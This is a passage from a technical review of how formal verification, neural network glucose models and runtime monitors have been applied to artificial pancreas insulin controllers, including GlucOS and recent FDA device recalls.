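The analysis was meant to help set the controller's gains, which doctors can spend months adjusting for one patient. The published rule sets the proportional gain Kp to the patient's daily insulin dose divided by 135, and the other PID gains follow from it. Kushner and colleagues analyzed 44 patients under this rule and found 38 free of predicted hyperglycemia, but only 2 free of possible hypoglycemia.

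They then tried seven values of Kp for each patient and looked for the smallest that avoided both. The best values were usually higher than the published rule gives, especially in patients with low HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose over the preceding months. From these results they derived a new rule:

- HbA1c of 7 or less: Kp = (0.52 × HbA1c + 0.036) × daily insulin / 135
- HbA1c above 7: Kp = (2.24 − 0.08 × HbA1c) × daily insulin / 135

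They also capped Kp at 0.74. (The printed formula takes the larger of 0.74 and the calculated value, which would make 0.74 a minimum, but it is clear from the text that they meant a maximum.) Under the new rule, glucose stayed within bounds for 82% of patients, compared with 5% under the old one.

The new rule's gain drops abruptly between an HbA1c of 7.0 and 7.1. For someone who uses 27 units of insulin a day, the rule raises the published gain of 0.20 to 0.74 at 7.0, but only to 0.33 at 7.1. The jump comes from fitting separate lines to two groups of patients, not from any equally sharp change in the body. A clinician would need to smooth it before using the rule.

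These figures are worst-case predictions, not clinical outcomes. In the study's table, glucose is below 70 mg/dL 85% of the time under the old rule. By contrast, in a three-month trial of the MiniMed 670G, the commercial system based on this PID design, adults spent 3.4% of their time below 70 mg/dL and none had severe hypoglycemia, according to *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes*.

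Missing safety features explain part of the difference. *Study Design and Data Analysis of Artificial Pancreas Device Systems* describes how the 670G stops insulin when glucose is low or predicted to become low. The controller that Kushner and colleagues reconstructed from published equations has no such feature, and they note that this could make their predictions too pessimistic.

The assumed starting conditions also make the analysis more pessimistic. It allows any earlier glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL and any insulin on board between 0.5 and 4 units. Suppose patient 1 had a glucose of 70 mg/dL and 4 units on board an hour ago, and glucose is still 70 now. The printed 60-minute model then predicts at most 47 mg/dL an hour from now, whatever the controller does in the meantime. Kushner and colleagues attribute violations to the controller only if they occur well after the start, so they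 don't blame it for a case like this.

The result for the new rule is harder to explain. The study reports no time below 50 mg/dL, although patient 1's model allows 47 within an hour. The figure may leave out the early part of each run, the models for other time windows may respond less to insulin, or the faulty constraints may have removed the worst nights. Higher gains make the raw command more extreme in both directions, so Gurobi would discard more nights and the new rule would look safer than it is. Repeating the analysis with corrected constraints would show which explanation is right.

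### How often the intervals hold

Kushner and colleagues state as a theorem that no run compatible with the models and the controller can exceed the computed bounds. Even if the constraints are correct, the theorem applies to a real night only if the patient's glucose stays inside the predicted intervals. They report at least 95% confidence in the combined prediction. The calculations below use their published figures, but the conclusions are this report's.

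Each interval extends four standard deviations either side of the average prediction error. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, guarantees that at most 1/16 of errors fall outside such an interval, so coverage for one model is at least 93.75%. With five models, the chance that at least one interval misses could be as high as 5 × 6.25% = 31.25%, so the guarantee for the intersection is only 68.75%.

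The study's 95% figure assumes 99% coverage for each of five models, so the chance that at least one misses is at most 5%. Kushner and colleagues base the 99% on the errors they observed, which were more tightly clustered than a normal distribution and all fell within four standard deviations. These errors support 99% coverage on the recorded nights but do not guarantee it on other nights.

They also tested the models on data held back from the fitting. On average, 95% of glucose values fell inside the combined intervals, which supports the claim for a typical patient. Of the 16 patients the study lists individually, 6 were below 95%, with the lowest at 88.75%. If every model had achieved 99% on the new data, none of the 16 could have been below 95%.

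These percentages count individual glucose values, but safety depends on the whole night. Five hours contain 60 five-minute steps. If each value independently had a 95% chance of falling inside its interval, the chance that all 60 would do so would be about 5% (0.95^60). Real errors tend to cluster, because glucose that is unusually high at one moment is usually still high five minutes later. The true chance is therefore probably much higher than 5%, but it cannot be calculated from the published averages.

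The test also used the insulin that patients received during the trial. The PID controller would have given different doses, so the records cannot show how often the intervals would have held under those doses.

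## Neural networks as patient models, and the use of verification in practice, 2018–2026

The group had fitted linear models to patients' records, although the body's response to insulin is nonlinear. In 2018 the group also tried neural networks. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training program sets to fit recorded data. Its inputs pass through layers of simple units called neurons. In the networks described here, each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative.

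### Choosing doses against predicted bounds

In *Robust Data-Driven Control of Artificial Pancreas Systems using Neural Networks* (2018), Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan trained networks to predict glucose 30 minutes ahead from the previous three hours of glucose and insulin. They had tried predicting five minutes ahead, but those networks only learned to repeat the latest reading. The latest reading is an accurate prediction over five minutes, but it doesn't help in choosing a dose because insulin takes 20 to 30 minutes to reach the blood.

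Each patient has three networks. One predicts the mean, and the other two predict an upper and a lower bound. Dutta and colleagues trained the bounds by quantile regression, which penalizes errors in one direction more than in the other. If F is the upper bound and G is the actual glucose, the penalty is:

- 0.95 × (G − F) when glucose is above the bound
- 0.05 × (F − G) when glucose is below it

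Raising F by 1 mg/dL saves 0.95 on each case above the bound and costs 0.05 on each case below it. These balance when 5% of cases are above the bound, so training settles there. (The printed formula has the sign of the error reversed, which would swap the upper and lower bounds.)

The group first aimed for a lower bound that glucose would fall below only 5% of the time, but that network predicted poorly on new data. Quantile regression needs many examples of extreme values, and these records had few low readings. The group settled for 20%, which makes the bound weaker on the side where errors are more dangerous.

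Every five minutes, when a new reading arrives, the controller plans a series of doses and delivers only the first. An optimizer looks for the plan that brings the mean prediction closest to 140 mg/dL while keeping the lower bound at 70 or above and the upper bound at 210 or below. It also limits each dose and the total. If no plan meets every limit, the controller drops the upper limit first, then the permitted range for the mean. If that fails too, it returns to the basal rate or stops the pump.

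The optimizer needs an exact description of the networks, so Dutta and colleagues wrote each neuron as the same four constraints that the earlier study had used for saturation. Those constraints failed for large insulin commands but work for neurons. A neuron's output has no fixed maximum, so the constant M in the constraints can be larger than any value the network can reach.

The safety limits have two gaps. They apply only at the end of the planning period, so a plan can meet them even if glucose falls below 70 earlier. When a plan runs beyond 30 minutes, the networks also use their own mean predictions as if they were measurements, so the bounds leave out the uncertainty that has built up in those predictions.

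The group tested the controller in two ways:

| | Patients' records | Simulator data |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 40 nights from each of 17 patients | 500 runs for each of 6 virtual adults |
| Stand-in for the patient | A second network trained on the same records | The Dalla Man model |
| Test runs | 100 for each of 15 patients | 180 for each of 6 virtual adults |
| Average time between 70 and 180 mg/dL | 68.9% | 92.95% |
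| Average runs with hypoglycemia per patient | 2.7 of 100 | 3.6 of 180 |

The records came from the same home trial as those used for the linear models. The networks for two patients missed the accuracy target, and for the other 15 patients the average prediction error was 7.2 mg/dL. In the simulator tests, the controller received no advance notice of meals, some of which contained 135 grams of carbohydrate.

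The result for real patients' records is hard to interpret because in about a third of those runs, simulated glucose began to swing by more than 20 mg/dL every five minutes, and the swings grew. Most histories with a sudden jump, probably from a sensor recalibration, led to these swings. Dutta and colleagues point out that the swings took at least 135 minutes to develop, so feeding in new readings every 90 to 120 minutes should prevent them.

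They also acknowledge that a controller may look better than it is when tested on a network trained on the same data. If the records contain a misleading pattern, both networks may learn it. The simulated patient would then respond as the controller predicted, and the test would not reveal the mistake.

### Checking that more insulin lowers predicted glucose

The group's next studies looked for one such mistake, a violation of the requirement that more insulin must never raise predicted glucose if everything else stays the same. *Verifying Conformance of Neural Network Models* (Narasimhamurthy, Kushner and colleagues, 2019) introduced the approach, and *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics* (Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton, 2020) applied it in detail to patients' data.

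A neural network can easily learn that insulin raises glucose rather than lowering it. People take large doses of insulin just before meals, and glucose rises after the meal, before the insulin takes full effect. The network receives the insulin doses but usually not the meals, because people record meals unreliably, so it can fit the data by treating insulin as the cause of the rise.

Ordinary accuracy tests don't expose this error, because the test data come from the same people with the same habits. Large doses precede glucose rises in those data too, so the false rule still predicts well. It fails when a controller gives insulin without a meal. If such a network forecast low glucose, it could also forecast that extra insulin would raise it. An optimizer that had to keep the forecast above 70 could then select an insulin dose for someone who was already low.

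To check a network, Kushner and colleagues place two copies side by side. Both receive the same inputs, except that one insulin dose is up to 0.1 units larger in the second copy. A solver then finds the largest possible value of

z = prediction with more insulin − prediction with less insulin

If the maximum is zero or less, no permitted input breaks the requirement, and if it is positive, the solver returns an input that does. The group repeated this for each of the seven insulin inputs, which cover the past 30 minutes. They allowed glucose from 40 to 400 mg/dL, changes of up to 25 mg/dL between readings, a dose of up to 5 units at the tested time, and doses of up to 0.1 units at the other times.

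They compared three small networks that predict glucose an hour ahead. The first has an ordinary structure. The second processes glucose and insulin separately in its first layer, as in the 2018 controller. The third has the same split structure but restricts the signs of its weights. More insulin can only lower the output of the first-layer neurons that receive it, and all later weights are zero or positive, so more insulin cannot raise the predicted glucose. Whenever a training step gives a weight the wrong sign, the program sets it to zero.

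| Model | Root-mean-square error (mg/dL) | Predictions within 20% | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 46 | 63% | Violated |
| Split network | 47 | 62% | Violated |
| Split network with sign limits | 46 | 61% | Proved |
| Forecast of no change in glucose | 56 | 58% | Not checked |

In the split network, an extra 0.1 units of insulin could raise predicted glucose by about 25 mg/dL, or 250 mg/dL per unit. The first example the solver found had an unrealistic zigzag in glucose, so Kushner and colleagues repeated the check with 10,800 glucose sequences from the patients' records and found violations almost as large.

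In one recorded sequence, glucose fell from 81 to 43 mg/dL, which is a medical emergency. The split network predicted 181 an hour later. Given 0.1 units more insulin 15 minutes before the last reading, it predicted 208. Even the first prediction would be dangerous in a controller, because it would suggest that the person needed more insulin. The network may have learned this pattern from occasions when people ate sugar to recover, although Kushner and colleagues removed sequences with a recorded meal before the predicted value.

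The sign limits barely reduced accuracy, but all three networks were weak predictors. Each got only 3 to 5 percentage points more of its predictions within 20% of the true value than a forecast of no change did. The check covers only the direction of insulin's effect, not its size. A network that ignored insulin would pass, and one that underestimated its effect could lead a controller to give too much insulin.

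Kushner presented the problem to diabetes researchers in *Model Conformance in Blood Glucose Prediction Tasks* in 2020, and others have since worked on it. *Guaranteed Conformance of Neurosymbolic Models to Natural Constraints* divides the possible inputs into regions and forces the network's output to stay within calculated bounds in each one. The artificial pancreas is one of its three test cases. *A Physiologically-Constrained Neural Network Digital Twin Framework for Replicating Glucose Dynamics* (2025) cites the 2020 study in warning that models without such constraints can learn patterns that are not causal.

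### The group's verdict in 2019

In their 2019 survey, Kushner and colleagues wrote that formal methods had "remained mostly irrelevant" to the development of artificial pancreas controllers. They gave three reasons. Searches require too much computation as simulators become more detailed, because each run takes longer and the model has more behaviors to test. Patients vary too much for one model, but proof tools could handle only simple linear models fitted to individuals. And the tools did not present the causes of a violation in a form engineers and clinicians could use.

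The conformance study made progress on the second problem by proving a property of a nonlinear model learned from patients' data. But the property concerns the network alone, so the result is much weaker than a bound on glucose under a working controller.

The shortage of suitable data was already a concern in 2015. That year Gregory Forlenza, a physician at the Barbara Davis Center, wrote an editorial with Sankaranarayanan and Maahs, arguing for learning from devices in use. Records from these devices could fill the gaps in the overnight trial data.

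The survey also proposed runtime monitors, which check a device while it operates. A monitor can compare the controller's forecasts with what happens and respond when they diverge. It follows only the patient wearing the device, so it does not have to cover every possible patient in advance. However, it may detect a problem only after the pump has delivered the insulin.

### Monitors tested on simulated patients

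In *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021), Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues placed a monitor between the controller and the pump. Its temporal-logic rules forbid certain commands in certain conditions, with thresholds learned for each patient from simulated failures. When it detects an unsafe command, it substitutes a safer one. In tests with two controllers and 20 simulated patients, it prevented the hazard 54% of the time.

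The monitor assumes that its sensor readings are correct or that another system protects them. This is a serious limitation, because sensor errors appeared to be the main cause of the violations in Kumar's searches.

The standard robustness measure in signal temporal logic does not reflect how long glucose stays out of range. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the logic with an operator that counts the total time for which a condition holds. The extended logic can express clinical targets such as spending less than 4% of the day below 70 mg/dL and less than 25% above 180 mg/dL.

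In one simulated day, glucose was above 180 for 170, 130 and 80 minutes. The daily limit is 360 minutes, so the monitor could report a violation during the third period, at about 8:55 pm, before the day ended. Across 100 simulated traces for each requirement, stopping as soon as the result was certain saved an average of 17.5% of simulation time. That makes searches slightly faster, but someone wearing the device would get the warning only after hours of high glucose.

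In *SENTIL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) monitor requirements that must hold with a given probability. They tested whether a controller in the UVA/Padova simulator kept glucose between 70 and 180 for 24 hours with a probability of at least 99.9%, varying seven physiological and sensor parameters over 1,000 simulated days. The controller failed too often in patients who were very sensitive to insulin and absorbed carbohydrates quickly, and glucose rose above 180 after meals with a probability of 4.3%.

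Quansah and Bonnah report that lowering the controller's gain from 0.05 to 0.038 fixed the problem for every parameter setting. This is surprising, because a lower gain normally means less insulin when glucose is high. The sample is also too small to show that the controller meets the requirement. Even 1,000 independent runs without a violation would give a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate, three times the permitted rate.

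### A partly verified system in use

People have used at least one insulin system with formally verified parts. *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) describes an iPhone app that reads a commercial glucose sensor and controls a commercial pump. One person had used it for insulin delivery since November 2023. Six students used only its low-glucose alerts, for two months.

GlucOS combines a neural network with a simple PID controller. The network can give insulin before a predicted rise in glucose, but it can get at most three hours' worth of basal insulin ahead of the PID controller. To test this limit, Venugopalan and colleagues had the network's program order ten times the correct dose for 21 virtual patients. Glucose was low 100% of the time without the limit, and between 70 and 180 for an average of 78% of the time with it.

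Another safeguard resembles the monitor the 2019 survey proposed. GlucOS calculates how much glucose should change given recent insulin. If glucose falls at least 30 mg/dL per hour faster than calculated, the app stops insulin delivery. If the mismatch lasts over two hours, the app alerts the user and switches to manual control. Over 90 days, this check was triggered 9% of the time for the person using the full system, but never for longer than 65 minutes. In the one week the team reviewed in detail, exercise caused all five of the longer episodes.

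To verify the insulin delivery code, the team rewrote it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and found nine bugs. The core dosing algorithms were correct, but the bugs were in parts that had seemed less critical, such as user settings, which interacted with the algorithms in subtle ways. A search that varied only meals and sensor errors could easily miss such bugs.

The proofs apply to the Dafny version of the code, but the phone runs a Swift version. The team translated the code by hand, line by line, and tested each function to reduce the risk of a mismatch. The proofs also assume that the sensor's errors stay within the manufacturer's stated bounds.

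The clinical results are encouraging but limited. In one week with the neural network, the person using the full system spent no time below 70 mg/dL, compared with 0.67% under the PID controller alone. The six students' time below 70 fell from 2.7% to 1.6%, but the study had no control group, so it is unclear how much of the drop was due to the alerts.

Venugopalan and colleagues state that no open-source insulin delivery system had used formal methods before theirs, GlucOS. They make no such claim about commercial systems. The complexity of earlier open-source code may be part of the reason. The main dosing function in OpenAPS, a widely used open-source system, has 1,192 lines of code and 63 inputs and settings, while the verified function in GlucOS has 25 lines.

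### Regulation and recalls

US regulators accept simulation as evidence but do not require a formal proof of a dosing algorithm. Since 2019 the FDA has had a separate device category for algorithms that work with interchangeable pumps and sensors. The rules for this category require clinical data, a study of whether people can use the device safely, and a plan for handling lost communication between the system's parts.

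In November 2023 the FDA also issued guidance on judging the credibility of computer models in device applications. It covers models based on physical or physiological principles and excludes models based only on machine learning. It therefore applies to the Dalla Man equations but not to a neural network trained on patients' records.

Two recent US recalls involved software outside the dosing algorithm. In late 2023 Insulet recalled the Android phone app for its Omnipod 5 system because the bolus calculator's interface ignored the decimal point if a user changed a dose and typed the point first. An entry of ".2" therefore became 2 units.

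The glucose searches could not have found this fault, because they start from the dose the pump receives and leave out how the user typed it. Code verification of the kind used for GlucOS could have found it if someone had specified that the dose ordered must equal the dose typed. An ordinary software test of a dose typed with a leading decimal point would also have found it.

In 2024 Tandem recalled version 2.7 of its t:connect iPhone app, which works with the t:slim X2 pump. The app could crash and restart repeatedly, and the extra Bluetooth traffic drained the pump's battery. The pump could then shut down earlier than expected and stop delivering insulin. The FDA reported 224 injuries and no deaths.

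The fault was in the phone software but affected the hardware. A model of glucose and insulin does not include a battery or Bluetooth connection, so a search or proof based on such a model could not reveal the problem. Sankaranarayanan's 2011 analysis of infusion pumps is closer to what this case needed, but that approach could have found the fault only if engineers had included the phone app and the battery in the model.
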